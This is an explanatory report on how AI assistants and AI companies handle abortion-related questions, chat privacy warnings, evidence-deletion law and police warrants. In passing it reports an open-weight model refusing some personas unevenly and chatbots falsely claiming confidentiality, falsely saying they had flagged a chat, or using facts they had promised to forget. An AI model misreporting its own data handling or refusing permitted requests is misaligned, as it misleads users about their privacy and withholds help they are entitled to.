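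A small model that someone could run on her own laptop may be less reliable. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked several models to fill in an abortion survey while playing women of different backgrounds. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused for about 8% to 10% of the 627 personas, and no other model refused. It refused 75% of the personas in the "Other" race category and about 8% of the white ones. Role-playing a survey differs greatly from asking about bleeding, but the result suggests that a personal detail with no medical relevance can determine whether a model answers.

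### What AI companies' rules allow

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional takes part. They don't bar the general information that Leah needs first. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says it should generally keep its opinions on the ethics of abortion to itself, but be plain where the evidence is clear. By that standard, Claude should say directly how often abortion pills cause serious complications.

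The rules for minors are stricter. According to KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show*, leaked Meta documents bar its chatbots from offering underage users "advice or opinion about sexual health" or information that helps someone get an abortion. Meta disputes the account, which comes from the magazine Mother Jones. Applied literally, such a rule would stop the chatbots from advising a 16-year-old about a missed contraceptive pill.

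OpenAI's principles for teenagers, published in December 2025, call for extra care over requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret and encourage teenagers to turn to trusted adults. Le Mahieu's objection has some force for minors, because many states require a parent's consent or notification before a minor's abortion. An assistant can explain that requirement, mention that a judge can usually waive it, and suggest an adult the teenager could talk to. These concerns don't justify withholding the signs of a haemorrhage from a minor.

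### State pressure on abortion information

Some states want to restrict the information itself. Since July 2026, it has been a felony in South Dakota to advertise anything for an unlawful abortion, including anything "described in a manner calculated to lead another to use" it for that purpose. The crime carries up to two years in prison, and civil penalties are $10,000 per violation, according to News From The States.

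The main target was Mayday Health, a nonprofit that had put up signs at South Dakota petrol stations reading "Pregnant? Don't want to be?" with its web address. The site links to pill suppliers but doesn't sell pills. Mayday and a South Dakota woman who wanted to wear its sweatshirt sued, and in July 2026 a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the law against the two of them (U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota, *Order on Pending Motions*, 2026).

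The state argued that the signs led women to illegal sellers, and compared them to an advertisement for methamphetamine. A doctor testified for the state that Mayday's safety information was misleading. The court made three findings in Mayday's favour:

- The signs weren't commercial speech, which gets weaker protection, because Mayday earned nothing from the sellers.
- The law targeted what people said about abortion, so its effect on speech wasn't just a side effect of regulating conduct.
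- Mayday hadn't intended to bring about a particular crime, so its speech wasn't part of one.

The state therefore had to show that the restriction was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and it didn't try.

An AI company can't assume that it would win the same case, because the order protects only the two plaintiffs and didn't settle whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. A state agent had used Charley, the scripted abortion chatbot on Mayday's website, and submitted its answers as evidence that Mayday was facilitating illegal sales. The judge left the speech question open because Mayday removed Charley shortly before the hearing and promised not to bring it back.

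The court's reasoning suggests that a company could strengthen its position by taking no money from pill sellers, either for advertisements or as commission, and by being wary of personalised help. A general account of how people get pills resembles Mayday's website, but step-by-step planning with a woman who has given her town, her dates and her supplier looks more like advising on a particular transaction. Asking fewer questions may therefore protect the company as well as Leah.

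Other states have pressured websites without changing the law. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that officials in Alabama and Arkansas sent cease-and-desist letters to groups that only provide information. North Dakota's attorney general objected to an abortion fund mainly because it linked to Plan C, which links to other sites that sell abortion pills. Missouri sued Planned Parenthood under its consumer protection law for describing the pills as safe. A small group may remove accurate information after one letter, and then assistants that search the web can no longer find it.

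Texas Senate Bill 2880, introduced in 2025, would have gone further by making it illegal to "provide information" on how to get abortion pills, but the state Senate removed that part before passing the bill, according to EFF (2025). In December 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the section of an Idaho law that made it a crime to "recruit" a minor for an abortion hidden from her parents, because that section covered ordinary speech such as encouragement. The court let Idaho enforce its bans on transporting and harbouring minors for that purpose.

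Websites can also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence is weaker for an AI company because its own model writes the answer.

### Which details change the answer

A doctor takes a full history partly because she may have only one appointment, but an assistant can give general information immediately and ask for a detail only if it would change the advice.

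The best example is the threshold for dangerous bleeding. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) tells patients to call a clinician if they soak two full-size pads an hour for two hours in a row. The World Health Organization's handbook for clinicians uses nearly the same threshold. ACOG gives the same threshold for a miscarriage, so an assistant can tell Leah when to get help without knowing whether she took anything.

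| Detail | What it changes | The least the assistant needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of bleeding | Whether she needs urgent care | Whether she is over the two-pad threshold |
| Fever | Whether she may have an infection | Whether it has lasted more than a day after misoprostol |
| Time since misoprostol | Whether heavy bleeding is expected | Hours or days |
| Weeks of pregnancy | Which methods and states are open to her | A range, such as "under 10" or "10 to 12" |
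| State | Only the answer to a legal question | The state, never the town |
| Whether she took pills | What moderate bleeding probably means | Usually nothing, because one reply can cover both cases |
| Blood thinners, a bleeding disorder, an IUD or a past ectopic pregnancy | Whether the pills are safe for her | Nothing, if she can check a list herself |
| Her name, who supplied the pills, who helped, her reasons | No medical or legal information she has asked for | Nothing |

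The assistant doesn't need the supplier's name, even though pills may be counterfeit. The relevant details are the drug and dose printed on the packet, which the user can compare with a description in the reply.

### A procedure for asking less

1. Put the emergency signs first if the question could involve bleeding, pain or fever.
2. Answer in general terms, covering the likely situations in separate sentences so that she can find her own.
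3. Ask a question only if the answer would change the advice. Offer ranges, explain why it matters, and make clear that she can skip it.
4. Leave identifying details out of the reply, even if she has supplied them. The assistant's words are part of the record too.
5. Stop when the question is answered. An ending like "Tell me more about what happened" asks for a story that the assistant doesn't need.

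The fifth step needs some judgment. A woman who has just miscarried may want to tell the whole story, and a curt reply would be unkind. The assistant should listen if she starts, but it shouldn't coax her into telling it.

### Leah's three questions

Leah first asks how late in pregnancy she can travel to another state for an abortion. A poor reply would ask for her state and the date of her last period, or tell her that abortion is banned where she lives and stop there. A better one needs no information from her:

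> The limit depends on the state. Florida, Georgia, Iowa and South Carolina allow abortion until about 6 weeks, Nebraska and North Carolina until 12, and Utah until 18. Most other states without a ban allow it until somewhere between 20 weeks and viability (around 24 weeks). Colorado, New Jersey, New Mexico and Oregon are among those with no set limit, though clinics have their own. Most states count from the first day of your last period. A few count from fertilisation, which gives you about two more weeks. Appointments can take time to get, so it helps to call early. Laws change, so it's worth checking the date on the linked list.

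The reply is longer than "24 weeks in Illinois", but she can find her place in it without typing a date.

Her second question is how much bleeding is dangerous after taking the pills. A poor reply would open with a paragraph on the risks of self-managed abortion, then ask when she took the pills, where she got them and how she is feeling. If she is bleeding heavily, she could lose several minutes answering. A better reply would start with the danger:

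> You need emergency care now if you soak two or more large pads an hour for two hours in a row, or if you feel faint or the blood is pouring, even if it hasn't been two hours. You need care today for severe pain that painkillers don't ease, pain on one side or in your shoulder, or a fever of 38°C (100.4°F) or more that lasts beyond the first day after misoprostol. Cramps, clots and bleeding heavier than a period are normal for several hours after misoprostol, and lighter bleeding can last for weeks. If you have hardly bled a day after misoprostol, you should call a clinician, because the pills may not have worked or the pregnancy may be outside the uterus.

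Leah may be afraid that seeking help will bring in the police, but a haemorrhage can kill her within hours. The assistant should tell her to get care before it gives any legal warning, and it should never soften that instruction because of the legal risk.

The assistant also shouldn't tell her to lie to a doctor. It can truthfully say that emergency treatment for heavy bleeding is largely the same whether it follows a miscarriage or abortion pills, and let her decide what to say.

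Leah's third question is whether the bleeding could be a miscarriage. A poor reply would ask whether she had taken anything to cause it. Another, easier to overlook, would combine her last two questions and tell her that because she took abortion pills, this is an abortion. She hasn't said that she took them. The assistant would have written a guess into the record as a fact, and a prosecutor could quote it. A better reply covers each possibility:

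> It could be. Bleeding is common in early pregnancy, and many pregnancies continue normally afterwards. If someone has taken abortion pills, bleeding usually means the pills are working. Symptoms alone can't show whether a pregnancy has ended, but an ultrasound or blood tests can. Pain on one side, shoulder pain or faintness can mean an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency even if the bleeding is light. The two-pad rule applies whatever the cause of the bleeding.

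The reply doesn't identify which explanation is right. She knows whether she took the pills, so she can narrow it down herself, and nobody can confirm a miscarriage over chat.

### When less detail gives a worse answer

General replies are longer, and a frightened person may miss the sentence that applies to her. They can also fail when the user doesn't realise that a fact matters. If Leah asks about bad period pain without mentioning a pregnancy, the assistant should ask whether she could be pregnant, because the answer could reveal an emergency, but it doesn't need to know whether she wants to be pregnant.

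An assistant also needs to ask a question or two about emergency contraception. Levonorgestrel, the common over-the-counter pill, works best within three days of sex and may work less well at higher body weights. Ulipristal, a prescription pill, and the copper IUD both work for up to five days after sex. Asking "Was it within the last three days, or three to five days ago?" is simpler than explaining every combination. Contraception is legal in every state, so the user's answer carries much less legal risk than the date of an abortion.

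When the assistant does need more, it should tell the user what she would gain and let her decide:

> I can be more exact if you tell me whether you're under 10, 10 to 12, or more than 12 weeks pregnant. If you'd rather not say, the advice for more than 12 weeks is the safest to follow, and a clinician can go through it with you.

If she declines to answer, the assistant should assume the more dangerous possibility and say so, even if this sends some people to a clinic unnecessarily.

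Companies may find the approach hard to adopt because their tests can reward the opposite. OpenAI's HealthBench test, for example, includes a category for whether a model seeks missing context. That makes sense for a cough or a rash, but training for higher scores could teach an assistant to ask Leah for details it doesn't need. A company could also score the same conversations by counting the identifying or incriminating details the assistant asked for but didn't need to give sound advice. It should count missed emergencies separately, because an assistant that never asked whether a user might be pregnant could get a perfect privacy score and still miss an emergency.

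## Warning users that chats can be used in court

The AI company stores whatever Leah types, even when the assistant asks her for no information. To decide sensibly how much to say, she needs to know who might read it later, and many users are wrong about that.

### What 18 users believed

Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 participants by video for 60 to 90 minutes each. All of them had already asked a general-purpose chatbot about sexual or reproductive health, and all were unsure about some part of what companies do with their data. They were especially confused about deletion. Participants thought they might erase a chat by changing a setting, contacting customer support, closing the browser or asking the chatbot. One imagined typing "Delete" but doubted it would work. Fifteen expected the company to keep copies anyway. Companies do keep deleted chats for a while, and they keep some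 flagged chats longer.

Some of their fears about the police went beyond the evidence. A participant in Texas thought certain prompts might raise a red flag that could be matched to an IP address. Another, in Tennessee, said people in states with bans should assume that their data go "straight to the authorities". Kaleva and colleagues know of no evidence that popular chatbots conduct surveillance like this. In contrast, the 21 people interviewed about using chatbots for mental health in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) frequently and wrongly assumed that laws such as HIPAA protected what they typed.

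Fifteen of Kaleva and colleagues' participants were comfortable with or neutral about asking a chatbot reproductive health questions in general, but 12 were more cautious when the topic was abortion. Of the nine in states with bans, two had asked or would ask a chatbot about abortion, and six avoided doing so mainly because of the legal risk. In states where abortion is legal, five would ask and four wouldn't.

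Caution about abortion also spread to other subjects. A woman in Tennessee wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but held back because she didn't want to share that, even though she had rated her concern about privacy at only 2 out of 10. A participant in Washington State, where abortion is legal, worried that if she asked about abortion out of curiosity and later miscarried, someone might conclude that she had ended the pregnancy. Someone reading Leah's three questions could easily make the same mistake.

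The sample is too small to show how common any of these beliefs is, and the team didn't ask the first three participants directly about abortion. The study included only people who had used a chatbot for these subjects, so it leaves out women who were too frightened to start. The researchers didn't show anyone a warning, so a company can't learn from the interviews how users would react to one.

### A notice at sign-up

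A company could tell Leah about warrants when she opens her account. Companies usually do this by linking to a privacy policy, which people rarely read. King and colleagues cite research finding that these policies take a graduate degree to understand and that reading every one a person encounters would take hundreds of hours.

A plain one-sentence warning at sign-up would work better than a privacy policy, but it would still come at the wrong time. A user may have joined to get help with a cover letter a year before she became pregnant. Therapists also explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, but their patients have come to talk about something private and can ask what the limits mean.

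### A notice when a sensitive subject comes up

The best evidence for a well-timed notice comes from a small experiment in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). The researchers gave ten computer science students office tasks to do in a copy of ChatGPT, using documents full of personal details, and didn't mention privacy. In the first session, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none used the privacy settings.

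In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a name, address, date of birth or similar detail. It offered to remove or disguise the detail and had shortcuts to the training and memory settings. Eight of the nine students who tried to send core task material then disguised at least some of the details. Eight students explored the settings and five used at least one.

That is a large change, but practice may explain part of it, because every student used the version without the panel first. The students weren't using their own documents, and one session is too short to show whether they would have tired of the panel.

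A longer study found a weaker effect. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that checked each reply for problems such as overconfidence or risky medical advice. The extension recorded its findings without showing them for a week, then showed them for a second week. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. But they questioned or checked 10.8% of flagged replies when they could see the flags and 8.7% when they couldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

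The difference may be because the students' panel let them act on the warning with a click, while the extension only informed people. Most of the extension's flags were about the quality of the replies, so the study is only indirect evidence about legal warnings. Users rated 80% of the flags about relying on medical or legal advice as helpful, but only 8 of 18 flags about private information.

The extension flagged more than two in five replies overall, and 69% of those in conversations about physical health. Most participants thought the frequency was about right, but the researchers were paying them and the test lasted only two weeks. Elangovan and colleagues point to earlier research in which people stopped noticing repeated warnings. If a legal notice had appeared under every answer about bleeding, Leah would probably have stopped reading it by the third answer.

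Warning about only some messages can also make the others look safe. Some users in the extension study felt more comfortable trusting replies that the extension hadn't flagged. Four of the ten students noticed or suspected sensitive details that the panel had missed, such as a bank account number, and did nothing about them. If a notice appeared when Leah asked about misoprostol but not when she asked about a hotel near a clinic, she might reasonably conclude that the hotel question was private.

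### The warning as a record

A notice about abortion, like a health-specific retention setting, needs software that recognises the subject and may store a sensitive label. The extension in the *Safety Nudges* study sent each exchange to a second AI model, and the researchers stored the exchanges and the model's labels with the participants' consent. Even without a label, a log entry showing that the app displayed the notice at 9:14 one evening would reveal that Leah had asked about abortion.

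The software would also mislabel some people. On 100 test conversations, Elangovan and colleagues' model agreed with the researchers 75% of the time about whether there was any problem. A second human reader agreed 71% of the time, so the judgment is hard for people too.

A warning in the assistant's reply becomes part of the transcript. A prosecutor could then argue that Leah knew the legal risk and carried on, or that she switched to a temporary chat because she had something to hide. A notice in the app's interface, outside the conversation, avoids this if the company doesn't log it.

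The students' panel shows another way to avoid a label. It ran its detection in the browser, before the message was sent, and looked for identifying details while ignoring health. A company could check on Leah's phone for names and street addresses and report nothing back. The simplest solution is to show everyone the same notice on every subject, which requires no detection.

### An answer only when the user asks

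A company could say nothing about chats being used in court until Leah asks whether hers is private. This avoids frightening users who weren't already worried. But Leah has to think to ask, and her question becomes part of the chat log.

She also needs a correct answer. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) describes a study in which people asked a language model about companies' privacy policies. Although the model had the text of the policies, 60 of its 368 answers had problems. Twelve repeated the policies' soothing, marketing-like language, and another twelve left out relevant information unless the person asked for it specifically.

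Assistants can be wrong about how their own chats are stored, sometimes overstating users' privacy and sometimes understating it. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five "therapist" characters on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities. All five claimed that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share users' data with third parties. One promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

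ChatGPT made the opposite mistake with a man caught up in a delusion. It repeatedly and falsely told him that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, according to an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reported in Fortune (2025). If an assistant falsely told Leah that it had reported her, she might not go to hospital.

Requests to forget something are just as unreliable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows ChatGPT using a fact in its next reply after the user had asked it to forget that fact. Copilot did the same with a fact that was still in the chat history, although the user had removed it from saved memories and Copilot had said it wouldn't retain it. These demonstrations don't show how often this happens, but anyone who types "Delete" to erase a chat is relying on the same kind of promise.

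Even the official controls may not work fully. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) gave invented personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The memories that users could see contained about 20% less information than the systems had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants later revealed, but all five still disclosed some details, including health information.

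An assistant shouldn't improvise when users ask how their chats are stored. Staff can write an answer for it to repeat word for word, with a link to the policy. The company could also test each new version of the assistant by asking "Is this private?" in a few hundred ways, including as a user who seems to want reassurance, and counting the answers that depart from the policy.

### A privacy control that is always there

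A control that stays on the screen doesn't interrupt anyone and can let people correct their mistakes. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group couldn't change their answers afterwards, another could edit them freely, and a third got software that highlighted personal details and suggested replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

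The software's suggestions significantly reduced the personal details in the transcripts without making the answers less useful. People who edited without help sometimes added new personal details. All three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so a company can't tell whether a privacy control works by asking users if they feel protected.

An AI company could offer a similar button to remove names and places from a finished chat. The button would have to change the assistant's replies as well as Leah's messages. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user deletes the messages in which he told Gemini that he lives in Paris, but later replies still reveal his location.

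Privacy controls can also mislead people about what they cover. One student in the panel experiment opted out of training and turned off memory, then stopped disguising personal details. Neither setting would stop a company from handing over the chat under a warrant. The label on the training switch should make that clear.

### Readers nearer than the police

Leah's husband is much more likely than a detective to read her chat. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health, quotes a woman who observed that anyone who wanted to know her deepest fears could log in and see everything she had asked. One of Kaleva and colleagues' participants shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. The participant found this funny, but a similar disclosure could endanger someone living with a violent partner.

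| Reader | How they might see the chat | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | Knows the passcode, or picks up a tablet that is still logged in | A temporary chat, and logging out on shared devices |
| Someone who shares the account | The assistant's memory uses one person's chats in another's | Separate accounts |
| Parent | Owns the phone, or has installed software that records the screen | Little, because monitoring software can record a temporary chat too |
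| Employer | Manages the work account or the laptop | A personal account on a personal device |

Jarin and colleagues warn that on a shared account, information left after a chat is deleted could reach the next person who uses the account. When they had Gemini send emails on a user's behalf, stored personal details leaked to the recipients at a rate of 31.9%.

A warning that mentions only police and courts would leave out most of these people, and it could also reveal a user's questions to them. If a banner about abortion law appears while Leah's mother is sitting next to her, the company has shown her mother what Leah was asking about.

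### Whether a warning does more harm than good

The main objection to legal warnings is that they may frighten people who need urgent care. Prosecutions over abortion are so rare that a warning could do more harm than it prevents if it made even a few women close the app before reading the signs of dangerous bleeding.

Fear of the law keeps people away from care. ACOG has long opposed punishing women for using drugs in pregnancy, partly because fear of punishment may lead them to avoid prenatal care. The woman in Tennessee kept her question about miscarriage to herself even though she had seen no warning. An accurate warning might have shown her a safer way to ask, or it might have confirmed her fears. None of these studies tested a legal warning on someone with urgent symptoms. A company could test several versions of a warning without tracking real patients by having volunteers act out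 an invented emergency and measuring how quickly they reach the advice to get help.

A warning can also imply that lawful behaviour is a crime. If a woman who is miscarrying asks about bleeding and is warned that her chat can be used in court, she may think the company suspects her.

On the other side, people want this information. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. About half the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted to know who could see their conversations, and one wanted independent proof that the company had deleted them. Participants in Kaleva and colleagues' study suggested a visible notice before a user sends a sensitive question. Leah would need to see the notice then, because she can't leave anything out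 of a question she has already sent.

The two concerns conflict only if Leah has to get past the warning to reach the answer. A notice that is already on the screen when she opens the app, and that never delays a reply or requires a tap, informs her with little risk to her safety.

### Three warnings for Leah

A company worried about lawsuits might write something like this, and show it above the answer when Leah asks about bleeding after the pills:

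> Your state bans abortion. Prosecutors can use what you type here against you.

The warning is only 13 words long, and people would notice it. But it comes before the medical advice, suggests that Leah has committed a crime, and gives her nothing to do except stop typing. The company also has to work out what she is asking about and which state she is in before it can show the warning. The warning doesn't cover the friend who paid for the pills.

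A line under the text box, in every chat and for every user, would be better:

> We save this chat. Anyone who can open your account can read it, and a court can make us hand it over. We usually erase temporary chats within 30 days.

At 30 words, this is short enough to read while she is thinking about what to type. It puts the account first because the people around her are the likeliest readers. It also offers an alternative that she can use straight away, if the last sentence links to a temporary chat. Nothing in it shows what she is asking about, and the company doesn't have to detect anything. Its weakness is that she will stop seeing it after a week or two, so it should also link to a fuller notice:

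> We keep this chat until you delete it, and usually for up to 30 days after that. Anyone who can open your account or unlock your phone may be able to read it, and so may your employer if this is a work account. We give the text to police only under a judge's warrant, or to stop someone from attacking another person. In a lawsuit, someone could ask a court to make you hand it over. Asking a health question is not a crime. If you might need medical help, get it now. If you think police or a court may want this chat, talk to a lawyer before you delete it.

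This warning has more than 100 words, which is too long to show to someone who is bleeding but about right for someone who has chosen to open it. The exception for attacks is deliberately narrow. If it read "if we believe someone's life is in danger", as many companies would write, Leah might think that describing a haemorrhage would bring the police.

Every sentence in the warning also has to be true of the company that uses it. A company that might give police the text of chats in response to a subpoena would have to change its policy before it could copy the sentence about warrants.

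A notice that names the conditions for disclosure is more informative and safer for Leah than broader wording, such as "we may share your chats with the authorities", which lawyers may prefer. Broader wording could weaken the chats' legal protection, as Anthropic's privacy policy did in *Heppner*. The court in *Warshak* also did not rule out that a sweeping customer agreement could remove the protection it gave to email.

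The company would do best to use the short line with a link to the full notice and keep legal warnings out of the medical reply.

### Telling the truth about storage and helping to hide evidence

People who enforce abortion bans may object that any such notice helps offenders avoid leaving evidence, and some people who supply pills illegally will use it that way. But the notice gives everyone the same information about how the system works, and the law doesn't generally require people to keep a record of their conversations. Choosing a temporary chat before asking a question is much like phoning a friend instead of writing to her.

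Destroying a record because police may want it can be a crime. A 2002 federal law sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation. It also covers destruction "in contemplation of" an investigation that hasn't started. Khairullozhon Matanov, a taxi driver who knew the Boston Marathon bombers, pleaded guilty in 2015 to deleting data from his computer and lying to investigators. Nobody accused him of taking part in the bombing, but a judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

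States usually handle abortion investigations, and their laws differ on when destroying evidence becomes a crime. Many apply once someone believes that an investigation is under way or about to start. In Texas, it is a felony to destroy a record to keep it from being used as evidence in an investigation that the person knows is in progress. The law also covers someone who knows that an offence has taken place and destroys evidence of it, even if nobody is investigating yet.

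Under that second part, a prosecutor could charge Leah with tampering if she deleted her chat to protect the friend who got the pills for her, even though her own abortion was not a crime. Editing the friend's name out of the conversation, perhaps with the button described above, could also count as tampering.

The reason a user deletes chats matters a great deal. Some of Kaleva and colleagues' participants had deleted chats because of privacy concerns or to keep their history tidy, and doing so for either reason is not an offence in itself. Turning on automatic deletion in advance is much safer than turning it on after a detective calls.

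In civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone files a suit, once a person should reasonably expect one. She may then have to save chats that would otherwise expire. Under the federal rules, if she deletes messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can let the jury assume they would have hurt her case.

An assistant therefore needs to answer similar questions differently. If Leah asks how to delete a chat, it can explain the steps and what remains afterwards, as a help page would. If she writes that a detective has just called and asks how to delete everything, the steps could help her commit a crime. A better reply would be:

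> I'd avoid deleting anything for now, because if the police are investigating, deleting messages can be a crime, even if you did nothing else wrong. You can usually decline to answer their questions until you've spoken to a lawyer. It's safer not to tell me what happened, because the police may be able to get this chat too.

The reply should include a number for legal help, such as the If/When/How helpline.

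## Responding to warrants, subpoenas and bulk court orders

Leah can read under her text box that a court can make the company hand over her chat. How much the company hands over depends partly on staff who may have only days to act. California gives a corporation formed in another state five business days to answer a California search warrant and file any objection, according to the code section on FindLaw. Staff who don't start working out the rules until a warrant arrives will probably comply without objecting.

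### Handling a demand about one user

Suppose a detective in Leah's state asks an AI company for everything in her account.

1. Confirm that the demand is genuine. In 2021 hackers posing as police got customer data from Apple and Meta with forged emergency requests. Staff should call the agency on a number they have looked up themselves. They also need a case number and a supervisor's name, because a former partner who works as a sheriff's deputy can write from a real police address.
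2. Classify it. The type of demand determines what the company may disclose under the Stored Communications Act. Staff should copy the records it covers at once, before the deletion schedule erases them, and copy nothing else.
3. Check jurisdiction. Many states have *long-arm* laws that claim power over companies elsewhere, and a company may have grounds to dispute that power. Police abroad usually have to go through their own government.
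4. Look for a shield law that applies to the company or to the court that issued the demand.
5. Narrow it. Leah may have opened her account three years ago, so "all records" would take in thousands of unrelated messages. Staff can ask the detective to accept two weeks of chats and to leave out her memory summary and files.
6. Tell the user, unless a law or a judge forbids it. With a week's warning Leah could find a lawyer and ask a court to block the demand. The email needs a neutral subject line, because her husband may see it first.
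7. Challenge the demand or comply with it. Companies have limited power to fight warrants. In 2017 New York's highest court held that Facebook couldn't appeal a judge's refusal to cancel 381 warrants for its users' accounts. Subpoenas and gag orders are easier to contest.
8. Record who asked, under what law, what the company sent and what it refused. The record doesn't need another copy of the chat.

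### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

OpenAI's current rules for police took effect in January 2026 and cover most of these steps. Anthropic's are shorter, and Google's apply to all its services, including Gemini.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content for American police | Only under a warrant or its equivalent | Under "valid legal process", such as a search warrant | Under a warrant |
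| Broad demands | Must specify the account, the kinds of records and the period | May reject them | May narrow or refuse them |
| Notice to the user | Before disclosure, unless the law forbids it or in exceptional cases | Unless it believes the law forbids it, or in an emergency | By email before disclosure, with similar exceptions |
| Emergencies | Police must explain why they can't get legal process in time | Imminent physical harm or death | Death or serious physical harm |

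The OpenAI (2025) policy also commits the company to telling users once a gag order expires. For preservation requests, which require a company to save a copy of an account without a judge's approval, OpenAI says only that it "may" tell the user when circumstances warrant. The Stored Communications Act lets judges impose gag orders on warrants, court orders and subpoenas, but not on preservation requests, so a company could notify users of those by default. Users couldn't destroy the records because the company would already have copied them.

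OpenAI requires police to submit requests through an online portal. Anthropic takes them by email and asks for the agency's address and a named contact, according to its *Law Enforcement Requests*. Email requests leave Anthropic's staff with more checking to do.

Anthropic also encourages agencies to seek data directly from the customer where possible. This makes sense when the customer is a clinic, because its lawyers can object. For Leah, it would mean a detective coming to her door and asking to look through her phone, and most people agree to that. Anthropic would do better to limit this advice to business customers.

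OpenAI generally requires an order from an Irish judge before disclosing a European user's data, and police in other countries usually have to ask for Irish help. A Polish prosecutor investigating a user's friend for supplying abortion pills would therefore face an extra step. That step may soon be unnecessary, because EU rules due to apply from August 2026 let a prosecutor in one member state send certain orders directly to a company's representative in another.

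### How many demands arrive

The figure of "more than 80 accounts" for the second half of 2025 counts only accounts whose data OpenAI disclosed in response to demands for content. The same OpenAI report lists 307 accounts for which the company disclosed names, email addresses, payment details or similar records. Some accounts may be in both groups.

| Company and period | Requests for account records | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
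| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Demands to OpenAI for content nearly doubled in six months, and demands for account records almost tripled. The 2026 numbers come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which doesn't list how many requests led to a disclosure. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests (83%) and 146 of 224 requests for account records (65%). Anthropic supplied data for both content requests it received and for 7 of its 20 other requests. When a company sent nothing, neither company's reporting shows whether it objected or had no data to send.

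OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the ten emergency requests. This is encouraging because emergency requests don't need a judge's approval, and the Act allows companies to refuse them. If a sheriff claimed that a planned abortion was an emergency, staff could refuse the request without violating any order.

Only Anthropic counts preservation requests. It received seven, covering 29 accounts, more than three times as many as its content requests covered. Police may have dropped some of those cases or may still have been preparing warrants.

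None of the reports lists the suspected crime or the state that made the demand, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many demands concerned a pregnancy. A company could publish how many demands it refused under a shield law. A single national total would identify nobody and would be useful even if it were zero.

### How California's law works

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1242*, passed in September 2022, defines a *prohibited violation* as a breach of any law creating liability for providing, facilitating or obtaining an abortion that is lawful under California law, wherever the abortion takes place. A Texas detective investigating someone for giving pills to a woman nine weeks pregnant in Dallas would be investigating a prohibited violation.

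Two rules then restrict what companies can hand over.

Under the attestation rule, a company incorporated in California must not comply with a warrant from another state unless the warrant comes with a statement that the evidence isn't related to investigating or enforcing a prohibited violation. The company may rely on that statement, and the code otherwise requires the company to treat the warrant like one from a California judge.

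The headquarters rule also covers companies incorporated elsewhere if their main offices are in California. It bars them from giving records "in California" in response to another state's warrant, subpoena or other legal process that relates to a prohibited violation. California's attorney general can sue to enforce it (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). Other people can sue a company over a disclosure only if the company knew, or should have known, what the investigation was about.

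The attestation rule in AB 1242, which summaries often present as the law's main protection, doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic because they are Delaware companies, despite being based in San Francisco. They have to decide for themselves whether a demand is about abortion.

Even the headquarters rule is open to argument. It covers companies that provide "electronic communications services". An assistant probably qualifies, because the California chapter that contains the rule defines these to include services that store electronic communications. The federal Act's definition is narrower, and under it an assistant looks more like a remote computing service. OpenAI's American operating company is a limited liability company, so a lawyer could dispute whether it is a "corporation". The meaning of "in California" is also unclear, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *California Poised to Enact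 Law Prohibiting Electronic Communication Services Providers from Complying* (2022), before the governor signed the bill. It may depend on where a company keeps its data and legal staff.

### A warrant that leaves out abortion

Suppose Leah was 18 weeks pregnant when the pregnancy ended at home. She buried the remains, and a relative told the sheriff. A detective suspects that a friend gave her pills. He gets a warrant for all of Leah's chats from March to June. The warrant cites only the state's law against concealing a death and does not contain the word "abortion".

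If the company is incorporated in California, staff should notice the missing attestation and send the warrant back. The detective can then sign one in good faith, because he is investigating a concealed death and the concealment law applies whether or not anyone had an abortion. The company may rely on his signature, and it gives Leah's three questions to the sheriff.

AB 1242 doesn't restrict what he does with them next. If Leah named her friend, he can open a case against the friend for supplying the pills. The Burgess case in Nebraska followed a similar path, and an attestation might not have changed its outcome.

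Leah's lawyer could argue later that the attestation was wrong, but by then the detective would have read the chat. The definition covers liability "for, or arising out of" an abortion, and a charge of hiding remains might arise out of one.

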